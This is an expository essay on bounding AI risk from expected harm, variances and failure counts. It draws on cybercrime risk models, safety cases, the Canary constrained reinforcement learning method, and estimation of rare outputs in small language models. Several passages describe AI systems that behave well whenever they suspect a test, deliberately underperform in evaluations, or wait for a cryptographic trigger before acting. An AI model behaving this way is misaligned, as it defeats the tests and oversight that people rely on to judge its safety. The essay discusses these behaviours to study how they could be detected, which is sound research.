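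SaferAI tested whether a reviewer would notice bad inputs. It falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewing expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test used only one expert, and he knew that some values might be false. He called a probability that had been raised from 70% to 90% "a little high", and several errors of that size in the same direction would greatly change the product of the probabilities.

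The effect of AI is harder to estimate. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, but only nine took part, and they covered only the ransomware scenario above. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered in the roles of five invented experts. Both groups covered the ransomware scenario, where the simulated experts gave probabilities close to the humans' but estimates up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. The increase in total risk based on the humans' estimates was in some cases more than ten times as large as the increase based on the simulated experts' estimates.

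In two of the nine scenarios, current AI appeared to reduce the expected harm. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, and removing a long upper tail lowers the mean even if the most likely value doesn't change. The upper bound that Markov's inequality puts on the probability of a large loss would fall with the mean, even though nobody had found evidence that large losses were less likely.

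### Expected harm is not next year's loss

The simulation varies only the parameters, so its output describes uncertainty about the average annual harm, not the spread of losses from year to year. The methodology paper states this, but its abstract also says the method will produce claims of the form "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages", which this simulation cannot support. The paper's introduction gives an example of the kind of claim the simulation can support: "we can be 90% confident that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion".

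The difference determines which inequalities apply. Call the uncertain expected harm M and next year's actual loss L. They have the same mean, because averaging the possible values of M gives the overall expected loss. Markov's inequality therefore limits the tails of both. Their variances differ:

variance of L = variance of M + average variance of L around M

The simulation supplies only the first term. Suppose a hazard causes a $100 billion loss in a year with a probability of either 0.5% or 1.5%, and each is equally likely. The expected loss M is then $0.5 billion or $1.5 billion, with a mean of $1 billion and a standard deviation of $0.5 billion. From these figures, Cantelli's inequality gives a ceiling of 0.0026% on the probability that M reaches $100 billion. This ceiling is valid for M but not for next year's actual loss L, which has a 1% chance of reaching $100 billion, about 400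 times the ceiling. The standard deviation of L is about $9.95 billion, which gives a Cantelli ceiling of 1%.

| Figure from the simulation | Limit on the expected annual harm | Limit on next year's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Markov | Markov |
| Standard deviation, with the mean | Cantelli | None beyond Markov |
| 95th percentile | 5% chance of exceeding it | None |

How much this matters depends on the hazard. If an average of 38 small firms a year pay ransoms, independently of each other, the number in any given year will usually be within about six of that average, so the yearly loss will be close to its expected value. Sabotage of a power grid causes no loss in most years but may cause an enormous loss in one. The methodology paper mentions a two-loop simulation as a remedy. The outer loop draws the parameters and the inner loop draws a year's events using those parameters, which yields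 a distribution for L itself.

Even the mean may be too low. Experts give a range for the average damage per attack, and the fitted curve has a fixed maximum. If one attack in 1,000 costs $1 billion, it adds $1 million to the average, but an expert thinking about typical attacks could easily leave it out. Both papers acknowledge this problem. The methodology paper says its approach will probably underestimate risk when losses have heavy tails, and it recommends modelling the tail separately.

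### From a risk threshold back to the model

Take an expected loss of $1 billion a year at face value. By Markov's inequality, the chance of losing $100 billion or more in a year is at most 1%. A regulator might start from the other end, with a maximum acceptable probability ε for a loss of a or more, and ask how low the expected loss has to be. The answer is

μ ≤ ε × a

If the regulator accepts a one-in-10,000 annual chance of a $100 billion loss and knows only the mean, it must require an expected loss of at most $10 million a year. With a higher mean, all the losses could fall in rare years that lose $100 billion each, and the chance of such a year would then exceed one in 10,000.

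The inequality can also check stated probabilities, because the mean must be at least a times the tail probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in reported cybercrime losses by 2031 if AI progresses rapidly. This implies an expected loss of at least $23 billion in that scenario, so a model of the same losses with a mean of $10 billion would contradict the forecast.

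A regulator who also knows the standard deviation of the yearly loss can allow a higher mean. Cantelli's ceiling is at most ε when σ² ≤ ε(σ² + t²), where t = a − μ. Solving for σ gives

σ ≤ (a − μ) × √(ε / (1 − ε))

With a mean of $1 billion, a threshold of $100 billion and a limit of one in 10,000, the standard deviation can be at most $990 million. A hazard that costs $100 billion once a century and nothing otherwise has the same mean but ten times that standard deviation. By Cantelli's inequality applied to the lower tail, a hazard with a $1 billion mean that meets this requirement must cause some loss in more than half of all years. So this route can be used to approve a source of frequent, moderate losses, such as ordinary fraud, but not a hazard with the same mean that is usually harmless.

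For comparison, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing happen less than once per billion flight hours. For a machine running continuously, that is less than once in about 114,000 years. To guarantee the same limit for a $100 billion AI loss from the mean alone, the expected loss would have to be below about $880,000 a year. The aviation rule limits the failure rate directly, so nobody has to infer it from average damage.

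The rule also specifies a unit of exposure. A fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would be at the limit if it averaged one catastrophic failure every 20 years. A company that runs a million copies of an AI system would have to decide whether an hour of operation means an hour for one copy or for all of them, and the choice changes the permitted risk by a factor of a million.

### Separating frequency from size

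Expected harm combines how often losses happen with how large they are. Keeping the two apart gives better bounds. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process, in which events arrive at random at an average rate λ and each causes a loss of random size Z. If the sizes are independent of each other and of the arrivals, the total loss in a year has

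mean = λ × (mean of Z)

variance = λ × (mean of Z²)

Suppose an event happens once in 50 years on average, and its cost has a mean of $50 billion and a standard deviation of $100 billion. The yearly loss then has a mean of $1 billion and a standard deviation of about $15.8 billion. Markov's inequality limits the probability of a yearly loss of at least $500 billion to 0.2%, and Cantelli's limits it to 0.1%. For a loss of at least $10 billion, Markov's limit is 10%, but the chance that any event happens in a year is about 2%, so the probability of such a loss can be no higher than that.

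Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed stories of catastrophes and a separate community of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. An agency would then combine and publish the estimates and commission another story. They model this on a US government programme that requires insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. One of the programme's scenarios specifies a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, the amount of radioactive caesium in it and the direction of the wind. In an AI version, a terrorist might use an AI system to design a nerve agent and expose 5,000 subway passengers in New York to it.

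The detail gives the underwriters something definite to price. Carpenter and colleagues argue that it can also restrain excessive fear, because an implausible story looks less likely once someone has to write out each step. That may be true of underwriters who price such risks for a living, but a vivid story can also make an event seem more likely than it is. The proposal keeps the writers and the underwriters independent, but that won't remove this effect.

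No such procedure covers events that nobody has imagined, so a ceiling from any of these models applies only to the losses that the model includes. Suppose the imagined scenarios have a total expected loss of $10 million a year, just low enough to keep the annual chance of a $100 billion loss within the one-in-10,000 limit. An omitted scenario that costs $100 billion once in 5,000 years would add $20 million to the mean and push that chance above the limit. Carpenter and colleagues treat unimagined events as a separate category, which shrinks as the stories accumulate. SaferAI's method leaves out a term for unmodelled routes to harm, for simplicity, and its nine scenarios cover narrow slices of cybercrime.

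The formal model in *Dark Speculation* also assumes that the size of a loss, Z, has a finite mean and a moment-generating function, which is the average of e^(sZ) as a function of s. If that average is finite for some positive s, the probability of exceeding a given loss falls at least exponentially as that loss grows, which rules out heavy tails. Of these assumptions, Markov's inequality needs only the finite mean.

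Another approach adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which the nuclear industry uses to trace accidents through chains of failures. According to the SaferAI methodology paper, assessors using the version by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) assign each AI scenario to likelihood and severity bands that span orders of magnitude. They can calculate the likelihood by multiplying the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows.

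Likelihood and cost bands can limit the tail more tightly than an expected value, though they look cruder. For example, a scenario with a yearly chance between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, and a cost between $1 billion and $10 billion, has an expected yearly loss between $100,000 and $10 million. An analyst who receives only the upper figure can limit the yearly chance of a loss of at least $1 billion to 1%, while the likelihood band limits it to 0.1%.

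### R-BED's rule on tail figures

Some frameworks refuse to give a tail figure without good evidence for one. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a procedure for deciding whether an organisation may deploy an AI system together with its tools, permissions and safeguards. Its basic formula for the harm that starts with a technical failure is

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × average severity given harm

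R-BED allows tail measures, such as the loss exceeded in only 1% of cases, where "a defensible loss distribution exists". Elsewhere the assessor describes a severe but plausible scenario, without having to give its probability, and reports these limits:

| Situation | What the assessor reports |
|---|---|
| Several routes to overlapping losses | An expected loss between the largest single one and the sum of all |
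| Two safeguards, dependence unknown | The Fréchet bounds on both failing |
| Safeguards with evidence of independence | The product of their failure probabilities |
| Tests without any failures | An upper confidence limit on the failure rate |
| A safeguard tested on and off | The upper limit on the rate of harm with it, divided by the lower limit without it |
| Several confidence intervals used together | A joint confidence of at least 1 minus the sum of their error rates |
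| n independent exposures, each with probability p | 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of at least one event |
| Evidence too thin for any of these | An explicit abstention, never zero |

These limits can give much more cautious estimates than the raw data. In an invented test, harm follows 12 of 40 failures without a safeguard and 1 of 80 with it. The simple ratio suggests that the safeguard removes about 96% of the harm, while the conservative ratio supports a reduction of only 59%.

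Markov's, Chebyshev's and Cantelli's inequalities are missing from the list. Markov's would fit well, since R-BED already calls for an expected loss, and the separate factors make it tighter:

P(loss ≥ a) ≤ P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × (average severity / a)

The last factor counts as 1 when a is below the average severity. In one of Srivastava's invented configurations, an agent fails in 4% of sessions, 1% of those failures cause harm, and the average severity is 70 units. The probability of a loss of 700 units or more is then at most 0.004% per session. Summing over sessions gives an upper bound of 4% on the probability of at least one such loss in 1,000 sessions, but for 100,000 sessions the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

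Srivastava sensibly refuses to invent tail figures or to let a low expected loss excuse a missing stress scenario. It is not known whether the procedure improves decisions, because the paper's seven hypotheses about its benefits are untested and its worked example uses a fictional customer-service agent.

### Arithmetic and geometric means

Some models report a probability of catastrophe instead of a loss, and the choice of average can then change the headline figure severalfold. The 2022 essay *Dissolving AI Risk* is an example. Its estimates are old, but the dispute about them applies to any model that multiplies uncertain steps. Its distribution over risk levels puts 33.2% of the weight on risks below 1% and 7.6% on risks above 35%. The headline figure is the geometric mean, 1.6%.

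Markov's inequality shows that 1.6% cannot be the arithmetic mean. If it were, at most 1.6/35, or 4.6%, of the weight could lie at 35% or above. The published weights also limit what the arithmetic mean can be. It is lowest if every risk sits at the bottom of its range and highest if every risk sits at the top:

lowest: 0.332 × 0% + 0.592 × 1% + 0.076 × 35% ≈ 3.3%

highest: 0.332 × 1% + 0.592 × 35% + 0.076 × 100% ≈ 28.7%

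The arithmetic mean is at least twice the headline figure, and most of the 3.3% comes from the 7.6% of the weight on high risks.

The ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean grows with the number of steps. Suppose each of five independent steps has a probability that is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The arithmetic mean of each is 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.4. For the whole chain, the arithmetic mean is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, and the geometric mean is 0.4⁵, or 1.0%. A modeller who reports the geometric mean can therefore lower the reported figure by dividing the argument into a larger number of uncertain steps, even if the probability of the catastrophe stays the same.

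The best argument for using the geometric mean of odds applies when the spread comes from disagreement between people. Suppose one forecaster says 1% and another 50%, and then both see evidence that multiplies the odds by ten. Their answers become 9% and 91%. The geometric mean of their odds, expressed as a probability, moves from about 9% to 50%, whether we average before or after the update. With the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, the order matters. Averaging first gives 25.5%, which the evidence should raise to 77%, but averaging the updated answers gives only 50%.

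This inconsistency disappears for one person who is unsure which level is right. Evidence that makes the catastrophe more likely also makes the 50% hypothesis more credible relative to the 1% hypothesis. The weight on the 50% hypothesis rises from one-half to about 84%, and the weighted arithmetic mean is 77%, as it should be. The probability of catastrophe is therefore the arithmetic mean of a model's distribution if that distribution expresses the modeller's own uncertainty. If the distribution is a collection of different people's answers, a geometric mean is a defensible way to combine them, but the report should say that it used one. Markov's inequality requires the arithmetic mean in both cases.

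### Adding up doubts

Developers sometimes argue in the opposite direction, from evidence to safety. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, and it rests on many claims, for example that the tests brought out the system's full abilities or that monitoring would catch an attack. Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, discuss a way to combine confidence in such claims, called the sum of doubts. If the doubt about claim i is dᵢ, then

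doubt that all the claims are true ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

Markov's inequality implies that the probability of at least one false claim is at most the expected number of false claims, which is the sum of the claims' individual probabilities of being false. This bound holds whether or not the claims are independent.

With 20 claims and 99% confidence in each, the total doubt is at most 20%. Assuming the claims are independent would only lower this to 18%, so the developer loses little by not assuming it. High confidence is hard to reach with this many claims. To be 99.9% confident in the whole argument, the developer needs an average doubt of only 0.005% per claim, and few claims about AI systems have evidence that strong. The claims could also all be true without together implying safety, so the developer has to add that doubt to the total.

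Dependence between the claims can reduce the total doubt, whereas dependence between backup safeguards makes them less reliable. If the same cause would make all 20 claims false, the total doubt is only 1%, because the doubts overlap completely. But the sum is valid only if each doubt includes the shared cause. The SaferAI methodology paper gives the example of evaluations that understate a system's abilities, either because the testers did not try hard enough or because the system deliberately underperformed. An assessor who overlooks this possibility will underestimate every doubt, and adding the doubts will not correct the mistake.

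### Deciding when the result is an interval

A range is often enough for a decision. A system passes if the whole range is below the regulator's limit and fails if the whole range is above it. When the limit falls inside the range, R-BED calls the claim unresolved, and an unresolved claim about a severe or irreversible harm blocks full deployment. In its fictional example, the highest acceptable rate of unauthorised refunds is 10%. After the first tests, the rate could still be as high as 13.7%, so the claim is unresolved. After the company adds a safeguard and runs more tests, the top of the range is 6.0% and the claim passes.

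A calculation can make a range wider than necessary, so it helps to check for this before treating a wide range as a reason to wait. Srivastava compares an agent with and without monitoring over 100,000 sessions. Without monitoring, the expected loss is between 1,000 and 12,000 units. Monitoring leaves between 42.4% and 74.8% of the loss, or 424 to 8,976 units. Subtracting these two ranges as if they were unrelated gives a saving between −7,976 and 11,576 units, which includes the possibility that monitoring increases the loss. But the unknown failure rate and severity are the same in both cases, so monitoring removes between 25.2% and 57.6% of the same loss, saving between 252 and 6,912 units.

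On expected losses alone, the company should buy monitoring if it costs less than 252 units and should not if it costs more than 6,912. Suppose it costs 2,000. One rule for such cases is to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is the difference between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded. Buying could turn out worse than not buying by up to 2,000 − 252 = 1,748 units, while not buying could turn out worse by up to 6,912 − 2,000 = 4,912, so under this rule the company should buy.

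The same numbers limit the value of further research. Learning the exact saving would help only if it showed that buying was a mistake, and that mistake costs at most 1,748 units. A study that costs more than this is not worth commissioning, whatever probabilities someone assigns to the values in the range. A cheaper study might be worth its price, but calculating its average benefit requires such probabilities.

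Even measuring one factor may not show whether the saving exceeds the cost of 2,000. The failure rate in this example is between 0.1% and 0.3%. If a study found that it was 0.1%, the saving would be between 252 and 2,304 units, and at 0.3% it would be between 756 and 6,912. Both ranges include the cost. Similarly, in SaferAI's cybercrime models, holding any one of the four factors at a single value leaves much of the uncertainty about the total.

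Comparing expected savings with costs makes sense for a company that could absorb the worst loss. It isn't enough when a single loss could bankrupt the company or kill many people, because monitoring can reduce the average loss and still fail in the worst case. Srivastava's example is a burst of failures with a common cause that exhausts the responders. When such a loss is possible, the limit has to apply to its probability, and if a model reports only expected harm, Markov's inequality is the only way to show that the limit is met.

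## Experiments that use a mean and variance in place of the tail

Engineers can often get a mean and variance without asking for anyone's opinion, by running a system many times or computing how it will behave. They can then bound the tail probability with an inequality such as Cantelli's, or calculate it by assuming a shape for the distribution. Researchers have tried both approaches on self-driving cars, simulated robots and small neural networks. In some of these experiments they also counted the failures, which shows how far off each approach was.

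### Planning a car's path

*Non-Gaussian Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles under Agent Uncertainty* (Wang, Jasour and Williams, 2020) uses moments to keep a self-driving car away from other vehicles. The planner receives a probability distribution for another vehicle's position at each tenth of a second over the next five seconds, and must choose a path that keeps the chance of a collision below a limit at each of the 50 steps. The vehicles can collide only if the other vehicle enters an ellipse around the car, which happens when a quadratic expression in the other vehicle's position falls below a certain value. The planner can calculate the mean and variance of that expression exactly from the first four moments of the position, without simulation.

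The planner then applies the tightest inequality whose assumptions hold. Wang and colleagues compared three inequalities by their formulas and assumptions, but did not test how close each came to the true risk. The stricter of the two limits in their main example was a 0.05% chance of collision per step. To guarantee that limit with Cantelli's inequality, the mean of the expression must be 44.7 standard deviations from the collision value. The Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality, which assumes the distribution has a single peak, reduces this to 29.8, and Gauss's, which also assumes symmetry, reduces it to 21.1. If the distribution were known to be normal, 3.3 would be enough.

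In the example, which used the Vysochanskij–Petunin bound, the car took wider, slower turns than when the planner considered only the other vehicle's average position. Planning took an average of 12.9 milliseconds across 2,000 optimisations, and that is fast enough for use on the road. The experiments measured planning time, path quality and how often the planner found a path, but they did not measure collisions.

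Wang and colleagues also proved a result that is useful outside driving: bounding each scenario separately and averaging the bounds, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities, never gives a higher ceiling than merging the scenarios first, and almost always gives a lower one. Suppose another driver is equally likely to turn or go straight, and the safety margin averages 10 in one case and 30 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Combined, the cases have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 10, so Cantelli's ceiling on the chance of the margin falling to zero is 20%. Bounding each case separately gives 1.0% and 0.1%, which average to 0.55%. An analyst who knows the mean and variance for each scenario should therefore not merge them first.

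### Measured recall in a security pipeline

In *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines* (2024), Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues built a probability box from published test results. In these pipelines, one AI model looks for vulnerable code, another program tries to repair it, and the first model checks the repair. The first model's recall is the share of vulnerable code it finds. If the repair program fixes half of the code it receives, the pipeline fixes a share of the vulnerable code equal to half the recall.

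The 2,328 recall figures collected from 115 publications range from 0.07 to 1.00, with a mean of 0.74. Running the resulting probability box through a simulation changed the nominal repair rate of 50% to a range from 3% to 50%. For an existing tool, AIBugHunter, a nominal rate of 44% became a range from 3% to 47%. The upper end of 47% must be too high, because perfect recall would give only 44%. The excess is probably random noise in the simulation.

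These ranges use only the minimum and maximum, but the mean is much more informative. Because mean recall is 0.74, the chance that recall is 0.2 or less is at most (1 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.2), or 32.5%. So the chance that the first pipeline fixes 10% or less of the vulnerable code is also at most 32.5%.

The minimum is also less certain than it looks. Mezzi and colleagues removed 30 outliers before building the box, and since recall cannot exceed 1.00, these were presumably low values. The figures also come from different models tested on different data. The box therefore describes the recall someone might get by picking a published model at random, and a particular model's recall on new code could lie outside it.

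### Training with Cantelli's inequality

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) introduces Canary, a reinforcement learning method that estimates moments from a system's own behaviour during training, whereas the path planner took them from a prediction that someone else supplied. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Here the agent also incurs costs for unsafe or wasteful actions. The safety requirement is that the total cost of an episode (one attempt at the task) has at most probability ε of exceeding a limit ℓ.

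A trainer could enforce this by counting the episodes that exceed the limit. But if ε is 0.1%, a batch of 1,000 episodes from an agent that just meets the requirement contains about one such episode, which is too few to learn from. Another common method limits the average cost of the worst episodes, and it has the same problem, because it learns only from the worst 0.1%. Canary replaces the requirement with a condition on the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the total cost, and every episode helps to estimate these:

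(1/ε − 1) × σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)², with μ no higher than ℓ

This is Cantelli's inequality rearranged. In the main experiments ε was 2%, so 1/ε − 1 was 49, and the mean had to be at least √49 = 7 standard deviations below the limit.

The algorithm estimates the mean by averaging the total cost over a batch of episodes. The variance also requires the average of the squared total, but the algorithm learns from costs that arrive one step at a time, so the squared total has to be split into per-step amounts. If the cost so far is y and the next step adds a cost of c, the square of the total grows by c² + 2yc. These increases add up to the squared total by the end of the episode, so Canary records each one as a second cost. It also includes y in the information the agent receives.

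Each update changes the agent's behaviour only slightly, so Canary can use episodes from the old behaviour to predict the moments of the new one. If no small change would meet the condition, Canary makes the one that comes closest, reducing the mean first if it is above the limit.

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on three simulated tasks. A four-legged robot had to run forward on a limited battery, a navigating agent had to reach a target while avoiding hazards, and another agent had to cross a small frozen lake without stepping on too many icy tiles. They ran each method 30 times on each task. The table gives the share of episodes that exceeded the cost limit in the second half of training, followed by the average reward.

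| Training method | Robot | Navigation | Frozen lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 69.4%; 1,321 | 51.2%; 69.0 | 30.8%; 1.00 |
| Counting violations | 3.0%; 203 | 6.0%; 12.1 | 4.1%; 0.96 |
| Worst-episode average, enforced by a penalty | 4.8%; 48 | 4.5%; 7.3 | 35.4%; 1.00 |
| Worst-episode average, enforced in small steps | 3.8%; 123 | 1.5%; 6.4 | 2.0%; 0.93 |
| Canary | 0.2%; 81 | 1.1%; 4.0 | 1.6%; 0.67 |

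Canary kept violations to 2% or less in all 30 robot runs and in 26 of the 30 runs on each of the other tasks. The next-best method, in the row above, did as well on navigation but met the 2% limit in only 16 of the lake runs and none of the robot runs.

The robot trained with Canary earned about 6% of the unconstrained robot's reward, but most of that loss may be unavoidable, since the unconstrained robot exceeded the limit in most episodes. Comparing Canary with the rival method gives a better idea of how much reward was lost to the extra caution. On the lake, the rival averaged 2.0% violations, right at the limit, and earned a reward of 0.93. Canary reduced violations to 1.6% but earned more than a quarter less. On navigation, where both methods averaged less than 2% violations, Canary earned 38% less than the rival.

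### Whether the guarantee held

In the robot and navigation tasks, no run met the Cantelli condition when it ended. The condition required the cost limit to be seven standard deviations above the mean, but the limit was typically 6.1 above for the robot and 5.0 for navigation. The following table compares Cantelli's bound on the probability of exceeding the limit with the probability under a normal curve at those distances.

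| Task | Cantelli's ceiling | Observed violations | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.6% | 0.2% | About one in a billion |
| Navigation | 3.8% | 1.1% | About one in 3 million |

Both ceilings are above 2%, so Cantelli's inequality did not guarantee that these agents were safe enough. They met the limit because their costs did not follow the inequality's worst-case distribution. On the lake, 22 of the 30 runs did satisfy the condition.

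Cantelli's upper bound was about 13 times the actual frequency for the robot and between three and four times for navigation. The normal curve gave estimates that were too low, by a factor of about two million for the robot and 30,000 for navigation. It implied that the robot would exceed its limit once in a billion episodes, but the robot did so about once in 500.

Even when the condition appears to be met, the guarantee doesn't hold if the mean and variance are estimated from a batch of episodes, because the batch can miss a rare disaster. If a disaster happens in 5% of episodes, a batch of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none, and the agent could then pass the 2% test.

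Tangri and Calliess prove a bound on how much an update can violate the Cantelli condition, but they acknowledge that the bound doesn't account for errors in estimating the moments. The bound also grows without limit as the weight on later costs approaches full weight, which is the weight used in the experiments.

Saw and colleagues' version of Chebyshev's inequality for estimated moments allows for sampling error. But with N independent episodes, its upper bound is never below 1/(N + 1), so a 2% guarantee needs at least 49 episodes and a one-in-a-million guarantee needs almost a million. For such guarantees, using moments saves few episodes compared with counting failures.

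Canary's main advantage over counting is that its estimates should stay about equally accurate as ε shrinks. The proof assumes that the ratio of the average fourth power of the cost to the square of the average squared cost is not too large. If a disaster with probability p accounts for nearly all of the average squared cost, that ratio is about 1/p, and the variance is as hard to estimate as the frequency of the disaster. Canary therefore has this advantage for battery use, which varies a little in every episode, but loses it for a rare catastrophe that accounts for most of the variance.

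### Estimating failures that nobody has found

Testers usually search for inputs that cause dangerous behaviour. If those inputs are rare enough, testers find none and can't tell a safe system from one that fails once in a trillion inputs. The Alignment Research Center's 2024 essay *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* sets out a programme for estimating the probability of such failures from the network itself. One motivation is that a deceptive system might behave well whenever it suspects a test. It would probably mistake a test for real use occasionally, so its probability of acting dangerously in a test would be tiny but still higher than an honest system's.

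The method needs a precise distribution of inputs and a detector that labels each output as catastrophic or not. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when 20 internal features are all active, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, even though such an input is too rare for any search to find. Without independence, the Fréchet bounds allow any probability from zero to 1%.

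In the simplest version of the method, researchers calculate the mean and covariance of the network's internal values, called activations, one layer at a time. Each layer first multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W, which turns a mean m into Wm and a covariance matrix Σ into WΣWᵀ. These formulas are exact for any distribution. The layer then applies a nonlinear function to each value, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The mean and variance after this step depend on the whole distribution of its inputs, so the researchers assume that those inputs are normally distributed. They then treat the outputs as normal too, with the mean and covariance just calculated, and move on to the next layer.

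For a normal input with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, replacing negative values with zero gives a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. If we know only the input's mean and standard deviation, the new mean could be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.5, and the new variance anywhere from almost 0 to almost 1.

The next layer widens these ranges because it adds many such values. The sum of 100 of them has a standard deviation of 5.8 if the inputs are independent and normal. If the inputs are only uncorrelated, the standard deviation can be about 50, for example when all 100 are usually zero but occasionally become huge together, with random signs. A guaranteed range would therefore become very wide after a few layers. Even with the exact mean and variance of the output, Cantelli's inequality could guarantee a one-in-a-billion failure rate only if the failure threshold were about 31,600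 standard deviations from the mean, whereas six are enough if the output is normal.

The Alignment Research Center therefore wants good estimates rather than guarantees. It also points out that accurate estimation is at least NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is likely to work for every network. It hopes for estimates accurate enough to reveal a system that deliberately causes harm.

The essay describes two basic flaws in the layer-by-layer approach. One is that it doesn't keep track of how the network computed each value. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes/no function of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks that the answers match. They always do, but a method that treats the two answers as independent coin flips estimates a 50% chance. The other flaw is that an approximate distribution gives some probability to combinations of activations that no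 input could produce. If the method excludes those combinations, its estimate is exact for some set of real inputs. The estimate can then be above zero only if that set contains a catastrophic input, and finding one may be infeasible. The Alignment Research Center suggests that a better method might keep track of moments without requiring them to belong to any actual distribution. Such moments could not support a guarantee like Cantelli's, which needs the moments of a real distribution.

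### Results on small networks

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested these ideas on language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the rare event was that the model's top prediction for the next token was a particular token chosen in advance. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type to find tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was allowed only about 65,000 runs, too few to observe most of these events even once.

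The simplest method fitted a normal curve to the gap between the chosen token's score and the highest score. Even after tuning on the true probabilities of other tokens, it barely beat estimating the same probability for every token. A better method split each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts. It then treated the parts as independent and paired every first part with every second part, which turned 65,000 samples into about four billion artificial ones. Importance sampling, which oversamples inputs that make the token more likely and then corrects for the oversampling, did best.

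Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search for inputs, because a probability can be easy to estimate even when a search is hopeless. For example, nobody can find an input that makes a good cryptographic hash function produce a chosen output, but we can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function's outputs as random.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same models and tokens as the 2024 study and found that the pairing method overestimates the rarest probabilities. They attribute this to activations that are uncorrelated but not independent. Importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest events and so estimated their probability as zero. The 2024 study had replaced these zeros using a correction tuned on the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

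Their own method breaks a rare event into more common steps. For example, a probability of one in a billion is the product of nine conditional probabilities of one in ten. The method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token, varies them, and repeats. It draws the activations from a fitted distribution with heavier tails than a normal distribution. In tuning tests, versions that used a normal distribution had a typical error score about five times as high.

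If overestimates and underestimates count about equally, the new method does better than the pairing method on the one- and four-layer models and roughly as well on the two-layer model. If underestimates count for much more, the pairing method does better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu state that their estimates are not certified bounds, and some were far too low because the fitted curve had the wrong tail.

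Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026; a different Wu) address the normal assumption directly in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Besides means and covariances, they track higher cumulants, which are combinations of moments that equal zero for a normal distribution and so record departures from it. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, their best algorithms estimated average outputs more accurately than sampling with the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage in estimating tail probabilities grew as the events became rarer. However, these networks had random weights and normally distributed inputs. Training adds structure that random weights lack, and any dangerous behaviour would be part of that structure.

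### From measured failures to catastrophes

Whether to use a loose guarantee or a sharper estimate depends on the decision. A regulator approving a system needs to know that the risk is below a limit, and the robot example shows how badly an assumed curve can fail for this purpose. A developer comparing two versions of a model can tolerate an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten, as long as the error is in the same direction for both. Cantelli's ceiling would be useless for this comparison if it were 2% both for a model that fails once in a thousand uses and for one that fails once in a billion.

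Canary's results also provide little evidence about limits far below 2%. For a one-in-a-million limit, the mean cost would have to be 1,000 standard deviations below the threshold. The robot's threshold was 150, so with a mean of 100 its standard deviation could be at most 0.05. An agent that uses almost exactly the same energy every time probably cannot do much else. Even if we knew exactly how the robot's battery use varies, we could not work out from that how likely it is to injure someone.

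The language model experiments did reach probabilities of one in a billion, which is rare for a single input but not for a service that answers a billion prompts a day. Researchers could check the estimates only because the models were small enough to run billions of times and the outputs were harmless. The inputs were random strings of tokens, unlike real prompts, and a catastrophe would probably require a long sequence of actions.

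Every such estimate also applies only to the inputs the testers chose. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a deceptive system that waits for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle before acting. If the testers cannot produce the solution, even a perfect estimate of the failure rate on their inputs would not reveal the danger.

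## Failure counts from tests and partly stated prior beliefs

If testers only care whether a system fails, they can run it many times, count the failures and bound the failure probability, the chance that the system fails on one randomly drawn use. They don't need moments such as the mean or variance of the loss. But the bound covers only the kind of failure they defined, on uses like the ones they sampled.

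### When every test passes

Suppose a system has failure probability p and the tests are independent. It then passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 tests, so a clean record of that length is good evidence that the failure probability isn't much above 1%. To find the limit for any number of tests, we set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 5% and solve for p:

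p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true failure probability is above this limit, the chance of seeing no failures is less than 5%. Testers who state the limit whenever they see no failures will therefore be wrong at most 5% of the time, which is what "95% confidence" means here. It doesn't mean that this system has a 95% probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on how reliable the system seemed before testing.

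The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If one test fails, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n.

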